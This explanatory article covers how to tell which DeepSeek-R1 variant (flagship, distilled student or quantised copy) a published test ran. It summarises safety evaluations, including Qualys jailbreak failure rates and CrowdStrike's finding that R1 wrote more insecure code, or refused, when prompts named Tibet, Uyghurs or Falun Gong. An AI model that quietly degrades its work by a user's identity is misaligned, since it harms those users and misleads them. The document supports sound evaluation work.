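# Establishing which version of an open-weight model a third-party report tested

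## What an open-weight release contains and how testers reach it

An open-weight model is a language model whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on machines it controls and sells access. University groups, security firms, government institutes and journalists test both kinds and publish their findings, for example that a model gives dangerous instructions, avoids some political subject or does badly at arithmetic. Testers can reach a closed model in only a few places, but an open-weight model may be available in dozens. What runs there can differ in size, numerical precision and surrounding software, and is sometimes a different model under the same name. A reader therefore has to find out what the tester ran before deciding what a published test supports.

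DeepSeek-R1 is a good example because its name spread so widely. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, alter and redistribute it. In the release notice, DeepSeek (2025) also offered six smaller models distilled from R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it produces a long stretch of working, called the chain of thought, before it answers.

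### The DeepSeek-R1 family

A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates how probable each possible next token is. The calculation uses multiplication and addition to combine the input with a very large set of fixed numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set by training. An open-weight release is essentially a set of files containing the weights, plus smaller files that describe how the weights fit together and how to format text for the model.

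R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model: large parts of the network consist of parallel blocks ("experts"), and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count determines how much arithmetic each token requires. Both figures describe the flagship, the full-size model of the release, so "37B" next to R1's name does not indicate a smaller version.

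Size also does not identify a model. Developers save the weights at many points during training, and each saved set is a checkpoint. Two that DeepSeek published, R1 and the more experimental R1-Zero, have the same parameter count and the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 46.6% for R1-Zero and 83.3% for R1 on IF-Eval, a test of following formatting instructions.

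DeepSeek made the six distilled models differently, by further training existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning samples produced by an intermediate checkpoint of R1. The distilled models thus learned to imitate R1's style of working, but they contain none of its weights and are not mixtures of experts. IBM's explainer *DeepSeek* calls them "fundamentally different from R1" despite their names.

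On 28 May 2025, the date that NVIDIA (2025) gives, DeepSeek posted an updated flagship, R1-0528. It also distilled the new model's chains of thought into an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. That makes nine models, not counting R1-Zero, and most people who ran one on their own computer did so through Ollama or a similar program. Ollama fetches models from an online library by a short label, and one label, `deepseek-r1`, covered the whole family. A tag after the colon selects the member:

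| Model | Built on | Ollama tag, late 2025 | Download |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | `671b` before the update | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (May 2025) | update of DeepSeek-R1 | `671b` | 404 GB |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B Base | `8b`, and the default | 5.2 GB |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | `8b` before the update | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | `1.5b` | 1.1 GB |
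| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | `7b` | 4.7 GB |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | `14b` | 9.0 GB |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | `32b` | 20 GB |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | `70b` | 43 GB |

Ollama's default could mislead testers about which model they had run. Someone who typed `ollama run deepseek-r1`, with no tag, got the 8-billion-parameter distilled model, and users had to ask for `671b` to get the flagship. By December 2025 Ollama counted 74.5 million downloads under the `deepseek-r1` label, and presumably few of them were of the flagship, a 404-gigabyte file.

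The model behind a tag can also change. Simon Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-0528*, noticed at the end of May 2025 that the command which had fetched the Llama-based 8B model a week earlier now fetched the Qwen3-based one. Two testers could have run the same command ten days apart and evaluated models from different companies' families. Willison recommended a longer, more explicit tag, then updated his post because the short tag delivered a more compressed file than the one he had named. He also listed the new flagship at 685 billion parameters and the old one at 671 billion, although they are the same size. DeepSeek shows 685 billion for the January model too, and the research firm SemiAnalysis traces the difference to a 14-billion-parameter add-on module that some counts include.

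The compression that caught Willison out is quantisation, which stores the same weights with fewer bits per number, making the file smaller and the numbers less exact. Ollama's `8b` package holds 8.19 billion parameters in 5.2 gigabytes, or about five bits each. The 404-gigabyte flagship, `671b`, also averages just under five bits per parameter. A tester who chose it was therefore still running a quantised copy, unless they picked a variant such as *deepseek-r1:671b-fp16*, which uses 16 bits per number. Other users upload their own versions to the same library, including a 2.51-bit copy of the flagship.

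### Why most testers do not run the flagship themselves

Willison tried the 8B model on his laptop and used DeepSeek's paid service for the flagship, since he had no hardware that could hold it. Newer flagships need even more memory. DeepSeek's 2026 flagship has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion with 104 billion active, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* (2026). At four bits per weight, Kimi K3's weights alone take up around 1.4 terabytes.

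A tester without a rack of specialised hardware can either run something smaller, such as a distilled model or a heavily quantised copy, or rent access to the flagship over the internet. The tester can rent from the developer or from a host, a company that runs the model on its machines and charges for use. Renting provides a model of the right size, but the tester sees only its name, not its files. That name can also refer to more than one version. "DeepSeek V4 Pro" covers both a preview of April 2026 and the production checkpoint that replaced it in August.

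### One prompt, there and back

A tester who wants to know how often DeepSeek-R1 refuses to help with fraud might send it a prompt asking how to forge a letter from a bank.

The prompt may go first to an aggregator, a company that offers a single address for many models and forwards each request to a host. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* says that this aggregator, by default, picks a host at random for each new request, favouring those with better prices, speed and reliability in recent traffic. Each host's share can shift within minutes, and if the chosen host fails, OpenRouter retries with another. A run of 500 prompts under one model name may therefore be spread across several hosts in proportions the tester didn't choose, and a repeat the next day may have a different mixture. Follow-up messages within one conversation tend to stay with the same host. The tester can keep all requests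 on one host by naming it and switching off the fallback. OpenRouter also lets customers filter hosts by quantisation level, which suggests that hosts don't all serve the same precision. Unless the tester asks otherwise, a request can even go to a host that doesn't support all the settings in it.

The host then receives the request at an endpoint, the network address where it serves that model. The host alone decides which checkpoint to load, at what precision, on which hardware and with which inference engine, the program that loads the weights and runs the calculations. Many hosts use vLLM or SGLang. The host may also cap the length of the prompt or the reply. It can make any of these choices without changing the model's name on the price list.

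A tester's request can include settings, and the host fills in any that the tester leaves out. The most important ones control sampling. The engine normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Guo and colleagues tested R1 at a temperature of 0.6 and averaged over 4 to 64 answers per question, because always taking the most likely token led to more repetition and less stable scores. Recent models add a setting for reasoning effort. NVIDIA lists low, high and max for Kimi K3 and says the published scores come from max.

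Before a model can process a conversation, software has to turn it into a single sequence of tokens, with control tokens marking where each speaker begins and ends. The chat template defines this format and normally comes with the model, since the model learned the format in training. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two chat models that were built from the same Mistral base but expect different control tokens. With the wrong ones, performance would be "drastically worse". If the template leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A template can also switch off a behaviour that the tester meant to study. In Hugging Face's example for a Qwen3 model, the formatted prompt ends with a reasoning block already opened and closed, so the model goes straight to its answer. Some users alter templates, including one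 who uploaded the R1 models to Ollama's library with a custom template that adds tool use.

The engine then runs the token sequence through the weights, draws a token, appends it and repeats until the reply is complete. The reply depends on which weight files are loaded, but it doesn't directly show whether they are the January or the May flagship, a distilled model, a quantised copy, or a version that somebody has trained further.

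When the model replies, a parser separates the chain of thought from the answer, and some hosts pass on only the answer. This can change a safety score considerably. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests on which a higher score means safer, Guo and colleagues report 35.0 for R1 with its chain of thought included and 58.0 with it hidden, both without an outside filter. R1 might explain the forgery in its chain of thought and then politely refuse the bank-letter prompt, so whether the tester records a refusal depends on which parts of the reply arrive.

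System-level safeguards are filters and instructions that an operator puts around a model, rather than behaviour trained into the weights. DeepSeek's own service compares each user query with a list of keywords. If a query matches, the service sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with a set of safety rules, and may retract the reply based on that review. The R1 download does not include this filter. Guo and colleagues recommend that other operators build something similar, but each host can choose whether to do so.

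### Three meanings of "the same model"

When a developer objects that a critic tested some other model, or a critic insists that it was the same one, the two may be answering different questions. One concerns the files: did both setups load identical weights, down to the last bit? Another concerns the outputs. Since sampling is random, one setup will answer the same prompt differently from one minute to the next, so a fair comparison has to be between probabilities. If $P_A(y \mid x)$ is the probability that setup A returns reply $y$ to prompt $x$, then A and B have the same output distribution when

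$$P_A(y \mid x) = P_B(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every reply } y.$$

The remaining question is whether A and B differ in the behaviour under study. The tester fixes a set of prompts and a score $g(x,y)$, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, and checks whether the average scores of A and B differ by less than a margin that would matter for the claim.

Two systems with the same output distributions will have the same average on any score that depends only on the prompts and replies. Identical files can still produce different outputs if the templates, sampling settings or filters differ. Matching behaviour on one test is weak evidence that the files match, because two unrelated models can both refuse 95% of a set of prompts.

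DeepSeek's filter changes the distribution of R1's outputs without changing its weights, because it replaces some of the replies. Guo and colleagues put 1,120 risky questions, half in Chinese and half in English, to R1 with and without the filter, and had GPT-4o label the replies. With the filter, the share of unsafe replies fell from 25.2% to 8.5%, and outright rejections rose from 5.6% to 27.3%. Someone studying harmful requests would therefore find a threefold difference in unsafe replies, while someone studying arithmetic would very probably find no difference, since arithmetic questions rarely contain risky keywords.

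Two setups can also behave identically even though their files differ. The user who uploaded the 2.51-bit copy of R1, for example, had merged several weight files into one. Merging changes the files but not the weights stored in them, so a strict comparison of files would report a mismatch.

The question a reader should ask about a test depends on the claim it is meant to support. The claim that DeepSeek trained R1 badly for safety is about the weights, and a test through a filtered service could miss the fault entirely. If the claim is that people who use DeepSeek's app get dangerous answers, it is about a service, which even a careful test of the downloaded files does not examine.

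## What results on a distilled model show about the flagship

A distilled model shares no weights with its flagship, so a test of one is evidence about the other only if the behaviour tested passes from the larger model (the teacher) to the smaller one (the student). Only some behaviours do. The training method partly explains which ones, and a few studies have run the same tests on both kinds of model.

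### How the students learned from R1

The intermediate checkpoint of R1 wrote several answers to each reasoning question among the 800,000 training examples, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. It also threw out chains of thought that mixed languages or were hard to read. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the finished set has 395,285 examples of mathematics, 211,129 of code, about 20,500 of science and logic, and 177,812 of everything else, such as writing, translation, factual questions and role-play. Some of this last group came from the training data for V3, an older DeepSeek model.

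DeepSeek then trained each student to reproduce these examples, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The student receives a prompt $x$ and the example answer, a sequence of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. At each position it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The training loss is the cross-entropy, averaged here over the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

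Here $\theta$ stands for the student's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. A token that the student gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss over two to three passes through the data. The student learns only from R1's finished text, without access to R1's weights or the probabilities R1 gave to words it didn't write. It therefore doesn't matter that Qwen and Llama split text into tokens differently from DeepSeek's models.

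This loss measures only how closely the student matches the examples. The training will teach a student to refuse dangerous requests only if the examples include refusals, and DeepSeek's breakdown has no category for refusals. The general data may contain some, since V3's training set presumably did, but about 78% of the examples are mathematics, code, science and logic.

After fine-tuning R1 on the same 800,000 examples, DeepSeek trained it further with 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, a rule or a second model grades them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the last 400 steps, DeepSeek added grades for helpfulness and safety. The safety grades came from a model it had trained on 106,000 prompts with replies marked safe or unsafe. The distilled models had no reinforcement learning, although Guo and colleagues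 say it could have improved them substantially. They also could not pick up the effects of the safety grading indirectly, because the checkpoint that wrote the reasoning examples predates it.

Guo and colleagues also publish scores for R1 just before this last stage, when it had learned from the same examples as the students. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, the last stage raised R1's score only from 78.1% to 79.8%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares replies to open-ended requests, the score rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. The students therefore probably resemble R1 more closely in mathematics than in general conduct. The safety tables don't include the earlier checkpoint, so we can't tell from them whether R1's refusals changed as much.

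### What the students keep from Qwen and Llama

A student gets its architecture, its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and most of its factual knowledge from its own base model. The 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3-Base, R1's base model, on 14.8 trillion, more than 3,000 times as many. The examples are too few, and too concentrated on mathematics and code, to pass on much of R1's factual knowledge. If a student gets a historical date wrong, the gap is probably in Qwen or Llama, and R1 may well give the right date.

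A distilled model can also keep safety training it had before distillation, but only one of the six students had any. The 70B student started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to answer requests and refuse harmful ones. It keeps whatever part of that safety training survived DeepSeek's fine-tuning. The other five, including the 8B Llama student built on Llama-3.1-8B, started from base models, which are trained mainly to continue text. Safety tests of the two Llama students can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to R1.

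### How much capability the students lose

DeepSeek tested the students on mathematics, science and programming. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level, four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so guessing scores 25%. MATH-500 is an easier mathematics test than AIME, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over repeated attempts.

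| Model | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 71.5 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 65.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 65.2 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 57.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 57.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.1 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.0 | 50.4 | 89.1 | 39.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.1 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.8 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 16.9 |

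The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. The 1.5B model is 13 points behind R1 on MATH-500 and 51 points behind on AIME. The gap also depends on how the tester scores answers. The 70B model is ten points behind R1 on AIME when the tester scores single answers. If the tester instead takes the most common of 64 answers to each question, the 70B model scores 86.7%, the same as R1 with majority voting.

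Distilled models clearly learn reasoning ability from R1's answers. DeepSeek trained the 32B Qwen base model with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps and without any of R1's answers. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, while the distilled model built on the same base scored 72.6%.

R1 leads in every column, so a capability test run on a distilled model probably understates what R1 can do. If a distilled model solves a reasoning problem, R1 can very probably solve it too, but a distilled model's failure is little evidence that R1 would fail. A GPQA score near 50 reported for R1 might be a sign that the tester ran a 7B or 8B model, though a bad setup can also lower a score. Guo and colleagues report no scores for the distilled models on safety, factual recall or following instructions, so evidence on those has to come from outside DeepSeek.

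### Safety tests on both models

Safety results don't follow model size in the same way. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran the same tests on R1, the 70B student, the original Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's closed reasoning model o3-mini. One test, AirBench, has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. The others had 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, 500 requests to misuse a tool that runs code, and 200 simulated phishing conversations. GPT-4o classified the replies on the first three tests, and a phishing conversation counted as safe if the model never attempted the deception. The table gives the percentage of safe results.

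| Model | AirBench | Cyberattack requests | Code tool | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.9 | 27.1 | 70.4 | 4.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 46.0 | 22.3 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6 | 7.4 | 49.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.8 | 14.6 | 82.2 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 70.1 | 80.9 | 95.4 | 95.0 |

The 70B student is less safe than the Llama model it came from on all four tests. Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on reasoning examples undid some of Meta's safety training. Someone who ran only the student would have underestimated R1's safety by 5.6 points on AirBench and overestimated it by 14.9 points on the cyberattack requests. With this many prompts, neither difference is likely to be chance.

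The phishing column shows no difference between the models, since both attempted the deception in every conversation. But Zhou and colleagues also had a model grade how skilfully each one did it, from 0 to 5, and R1 averaged 2.89 while the student averaged 1.96. The student's results therefore understate how much damage the flagship could do.

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), a team from the telecoms company China Unicom, tested Chinese-language safety using a benchmark with two kinds of task. In one, the model identifies risky content in multiple-choice questions. In the other, the team asked it risky questions directly and measured how often it refused and how often its reply was harmful. Their tables include R1 only in an average over seven models, but they also list the scores of the six students, so R1's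 own scores can be calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Risky content identified (%) | Risky questions refused (%) | Harmful replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (by subtraction) | 71.4 | 67.6 | 0.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 82.6 | 55.1 | 3.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 82.1 | 62.9 | 0.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 81.9 | 59.4 | 1.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 76.5 | 59.4 | 3.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.5 | 60.5 | 3.0 |
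| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 54.4 | 59.0 | 7.1 |

R1 is worse than four of its six distilled models at identifying risky content, yet it refuses more often than any of them and gives the fewest harmful replies. The safety grading in R1's last training stage may have taught it to decline without making it better at multiple-choice questions about risk, but the study can't show that. The results do show that, even within one benchmark, a distilled model can look safer or less safe than its flagship depending on the task.

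Zhang and colleagues also conclude that distillation harms safety. They compared each student with an Instruct model of the same family and size. Average risk identification fell from 76.2% to 74.0% and refusals fell slightly, but harmful replies also fell, from 5.6% to 3.1%. However, five of the six students didn't start from those Instruct models, so their comparisons mix the effect of distillation with that of instruction training the students never had. Only the 70B pair shows the same model before and after distillation. In that pair, risk identification fell from 87.4% to 82.6%, but refusals rose from 52.5% to 55.1% and harmful replies halved.

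The same student looks less safe than its Llama parent on all of Zhou and colleagues' tests, but safer in Chinese on two measures out of three. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it improved in Chinese because Llama had seen little Chinese in its original training, and the distillation examples, many of them in Chinese, helped it understand and refuse the questions.

### A political pattern that passed to the student

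CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a case in which the student seems to follow the flagship closely. The security company asked models to write code for 50 tasks. It varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, to describe different customers and places. With 121 variants per task and five attempts at each, every model received 30,250 prompts. Another model judged how secure the code was. When a person checked 85 of the replies, the judge was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

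On the same tasks, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the system prompt mentioned no customer or place, and in 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The size of this effect is quite uncertain, because CrowdStrike chose the example from more than a hundred, and if the 27.2% comes from a single variant, it is based on 250 replies and has a margin of error of five or six points. However, CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several mentions, including Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

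R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some cases it planned the whole answer in its chain of thought, then replied with a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded 671B weights to rule out filters on DeepSeek's own service, so the refusals must come from the model itself.

CrowdStrike gave the 70B student the same prompts and reported that the findings "largely translate one-to-one", with the student's biases often more extreme. Western models almost always wrote the code for Falun Gong, so Llama is an unlikely source of the pattern, and the student presumably learned it from DeepSeek's examples. This is the best evidence so far that a distilled model can reveal something about the flagship beyond its reasoning ability. But CrowdStrike gives no figures for the student, so readers can't use a student's rate to estimate R1's.

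CrowdStrike's article also explains in a short section that it uses "R1" only for the 671B model, though people call the distilled models "R1" too.

### Reports that tested only a distilled model

The security company Qualys published its results within two weeks of R1's release. *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* (Bachwani, 2025) describes how Qualys used a product it had just launched to test the 8B Llama student. The model failed 61% of 891 tests across 16 risk categories. It also failed 58% of 885 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

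The title names only DeepSeek, and the line beneath it describes the article as an analysis of "DeepSeek's flagship reasoning model". Bachwani correctly states in the introduction and conclusion that Qualys tested the distilled 8B variant, but writes in between that "DeepSeek R1" struggled to resist the attacks. Someone who reads only the title and the line beneath it will wrongly think that Qualys tested the flagship.

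The trade publication MITSMR Middle East was more careful in one respect when it covered the findings. The headline, *DeepSeek Fails 58% of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI*, also drops the qualifier, but the line below it says "DeepSeek-R1 LLaMA 8B", and the article keeps using that name. It doesn't explain that this is a Llama model trained on R1's answers, so readers who don't know the R1 family could easily take "LLaMA 8B" for a version number.

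We can learn little from the Qualys results about how well DeepSeek trained R1 for safety. The 8B student had neither Meta's instruction training nor R1's safety grading, so we would expect a high failure rate. Some of the 61% failure rate also reflects the model's knowledge more than its safety. MITSMR Middle East reports that the model passed only 21% of the tests for factual inconsistencies, and a model with 671 billion parameters would probably do better on those.

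R1 would not necessarily have done better overall. In DeepSeek's own jailbreak tests, the R1 weights without a filter gave unsafe replies 85.9% of the time. DeepSeek used different prompts and a different judge, so this figure can't be compared directly with Qualys's 58%. But it gives no reason to assume that Qualys's result makes R1 look less safe than it is.

*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, an academic comparison by Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues from the same weeks, also tested a distilled model under the flagship's name. The team used the 70B version because larger models wouldn't run on its server, which had a single 48-gigabyte graphics card. They sent each model 1,260 prompts from ASTRAL, a tool that generates unsafe prompts automatically. The distilled model gave 151 unsafe replies (12.0%), against 15 (1.2%) for a pre-release version of o3-mini.

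The phrase "70b version" appears in the abstract but not in the title or in the heading of the first finding, which calls DeepSeek-R1 unsafe compared with OpenAI's latest models. The methods section describes the model as the second largest in DeepSeek's first generation of reasoning models. This is accurate about its size, but it suggests a smaller R1 rather than a retrained Llama.

The test setup, as well as the use of a student model, limits what these results show about the flagship. Arrieta and colleagues ran the student through Ollama, whose standard 70B package is a quantised copy, and kept the default limit of 2,048 tokens per reply. DeepSeek allowed 32,768 tokens in its own tests because R1's chains of thought can be very long. In the comparison with o3-mini, OpenAI's system blocked 565 prompts before they reached the model, and the team counted these as safe. They acknowledge that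 they were in effect testing OpenAI's whole system. Without the blocked prompts, o3-mini gave 15 unsafe replies to 695 prompts, or 2.2%. That is still much lower than 12%, but nobody knows how o3-mini would have answered the blocked prompts.

Part of the conclusion probably still holds for the flagship. Zhou and colleagues compared R1 and the 70B student with o3-mini, and both did much worse on all four tests. It is reasonable to believe that R1's weights are less safe than OpenAI's service, but these results don't support the claim that they are ten times less safe.

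### When a small model can stand in for the flagship

Researchers have good reasons to test small models. DeepSeek's sample code for R1 spreads the model over 16 data-centre processors, while Arrieta and colleagues needed one graphics card to test a small one. A team with its own copy of a model can repeat a test thousands of times, record the values the network computes for each token, and retrain the model to see what changes. A rented flagship usually returns only text. Most universities could not do much of the research on why models refuse or comply if they had to use flagships.

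DeepSeek itself uses small models this way. Before scaling up to R1, it ran preparatory experiments on a model of about 30 billion parameters, and it used the 7B student to study a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language. But if it had relied on small models alone, it would have given up on the method that produced R1. Early in the project, it tried reinforcement learning on a 7B and a 16B model, and their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully. The gains appeared only at 32 billion parameters and above.

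In a more encouraging case, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and all six students on about 50,000 examples of safe behaviour and reasoning, then repeated the Chinese benchmark. Every model became better at identifying risky content. The 1.5B student improved by 5.3 points and R1 by 20.3. The students' gains correctly indicated that the training would help R1, but the smallest student's gain was only about a quarter of R1's.

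A small model's results are more likely to apply to the flagship when the small model could have learned the behaviour from the teacher's examples, as it apparently did with the political pattern. They are a poor guide when the behaviour depends on factual knowledge or on the flagship's later reinforcement learning. Even when the behaviour plausibly transferred, the flagship's rate could be higher or lower than the small model's. Applying a percentage to the flagship therefore requires a paired test, in which both models answer the same prompts under the same settings and the same judge scores the answers.

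A paired test can be fairly small. Suppose a tester runs $N$ prompts on the student alone and another $n$ prompts of the same kind on both models. Let $g_F$ and $g_S$ be the flagship's and the student's scores on a prompt, for example 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The flagship's average can then be estimated as

$$\hat{\mu}_F = \bar{g}_S + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(g_{F,i} - g_{S,i}\right)$$

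This is the student's average on the large set plus the average difference on the shared one. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_S^2}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g_F - g_S)}{n},$$

whereas the flagship's $n$ replies on their own would give $\sigma_F^2/n$. The student's results therefore help only if the two models tend to refuse the same prompts. If each refuses about half, and $N$ is very large, they have to agree on more than three-quarters of the prompts.

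If a tester runs 300 prompts on both models and 5,000 on the student, and the models agree on 90% of the shared prompts, the margin of error is about 3.8 points, compared with 5.7 points from the flagship's replies alone. If the models agree on only 60%, the margin grows to 7.3 points, and the tester would do better to ignore the student's results. The models' average refusal rates don't show how often they agree, because two models can each refuse half of the prompts and never refuse the same one.

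The correction also holds only for the kind of prompt that produced it. On AirBench, R1 was 5.6 points safer than the 70B student. Adding 5.6 points to the student's 22.3% on the cyberattack requests would predict 27.9% for R1, but the measured figure was 7.4%. Each new pair of models also needs its own test. The 8B model that DeepSeek distilled from R1-0528 has a different teacher and a different base from the 8B model that Qualys tested, so a correction for one could be wrong for the other.

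## How reduced numerical precision changes a model's behaviour

A quantised copy is closer to the flagship than a distilled model is, because it uses the flagship's own weights, rounded. Rounding to 8 bits usually does little harm, but rounding to 2 or 3 bits can do a lot. At precisions in between, the effect depends on the model, the rounding method and the behaviour being tested. A copy that does mathematics as well as the original may still differ in which requests it refuses.

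### Rounding a block of weights

Four bits can encode only sixteen values, so a 4-bit copy has to replace every weight with one of sixteen allowed numbers. Quantisation programs choose those numbers separately for each small block of weights, often 32 or 64 at a time. In a simple version, the program takes the largest weight in the block, ignoring signs, and divides it by 7 to get the block's scale, $s$. It then divides each weight $w_i$ by the scale and rounds the result to a whole number $q_i$ between −7 and 7. The file stores the whole numbers and the scale, and the inference engine multiplies them to recover an approximate weight $\hat{w}_i$:

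$$s = \frac{\max_i |w_i|}{7}, \qquad q_i = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{w}_i = s\,q_i$$

Take a block of just four weights: 0.12, −0.70, 0.33 and 0.04. The largest is 0.70, so the scale is 0.10.

| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored number | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
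| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

No single error can exceed half the scale, which is 0.05 here, but errors can add up. If the model multiplies each of these weights by an input of 1 and sums the results, the original gives −0.21 and the copy gives −0.30. One large weight also makes rounding coarser for the whole block. If the second weight were −2.80, the scale would be 0.40, and both 0.12 and 0.04 would round to zero. At 8 bits, the stored numbers go up to 127, so the step between allowed values in the original block shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.0055.

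The scales also take up space. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, lists 4-bit copies that average 4.5 bits per weight with blocks of 64 weights and 5 bits with blocks of 32. Some formats also store certain parts of the model more precisely than others. `Q4_K_M`, a common level in GGUF (the file format Ollama uses), does this.

More careful methods calibrate first: they run sample text through the model before rounding to find which weights matter most, then round in a way that protects those weights. GPTQ and AWQ do this, and llama.cpp, the engine Ollama builds on, can do something similar with an "importance matrix". Two 4-bit copies of the same model can therefore contain quite different errors.

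### Native precision is not always 16-bit

The right baseline for judging reduced precision is the format in which the developer released the model. DeepSeek released R1 in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, so an FP8 copy of R1 has the model's original precision, even though people often use "full precision" to mean 16 bits per weight, usually in a format called BF16. The 16-bit variant in Ollama's library is about twice the size but can't contain more information than the FP8 release it came from.

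Kimi K2 Thinking's native format is INT4, or 4-bit whole numbers with scales. Moonshot AI used quantisation-aware training, in which the model works with rounded weights so that training can compensate for the rounding. According to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking*, all the published benchmark scores come from the INT4 version. For Kimi K3, NVIDIA lists quantisation-aware training from supervised fine-tuning onward. The weights are in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, and the values that pass between layers are in an 8-bit one.

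Converting such a model to a different format can add error even if the number of bits stays the same. The allowed values in MXFP4 are unevenly spaced: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with their negatives, multiplied by a scale. If someone uses the simple method above to convert a block whose largest value is 6, the new step is 6/7, or about 0.86, and 0.5 and 1 both become 0.86. The new copy is still 4-bit, but two weights that had different values after the developer's training are now equal.

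A format that suits one model can also be a poor choice for another. When Kaya converted three ordinary 16-bit models to MXFP4 after training, the models predicted reference text less well than they did in the default 4-bit format. This result is weak evidence about Kimi K3, because Moonshot trained that model's weights for MXFP4.

### Effects on capability

In *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a team at China Unicom compared quantised copies of the full 671B R1 with the FP8 model behind DeepSeek's API. The scores are percentages, and the bit widths are averages over the whole file.

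| Test | FP8, through DeepSeek's API | Q4_K_M (4.8 bits) | Q3_K_M (3.8 bits) | Unsloth dynamic (2.7 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.5 | 75.4 | 72.5 | 75.8 |
| GPQA | 69.6 | 70.0 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 64.2 | 62.4 | 62.0 | 61.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 91.0 | 90.1 | 89.9 | 89.7 |
| Weighted average of nine tests | 85.8 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 85.0 |

The 4-bit copy loses less than one point on average. Its two-point loss on AIME is within the noise, since the test has only 30 questions and scores varied by three points or more between runs. The team's AIME score from DeepSeek's own API was also about two points below the 79.8 that DeepSeek published for R1.

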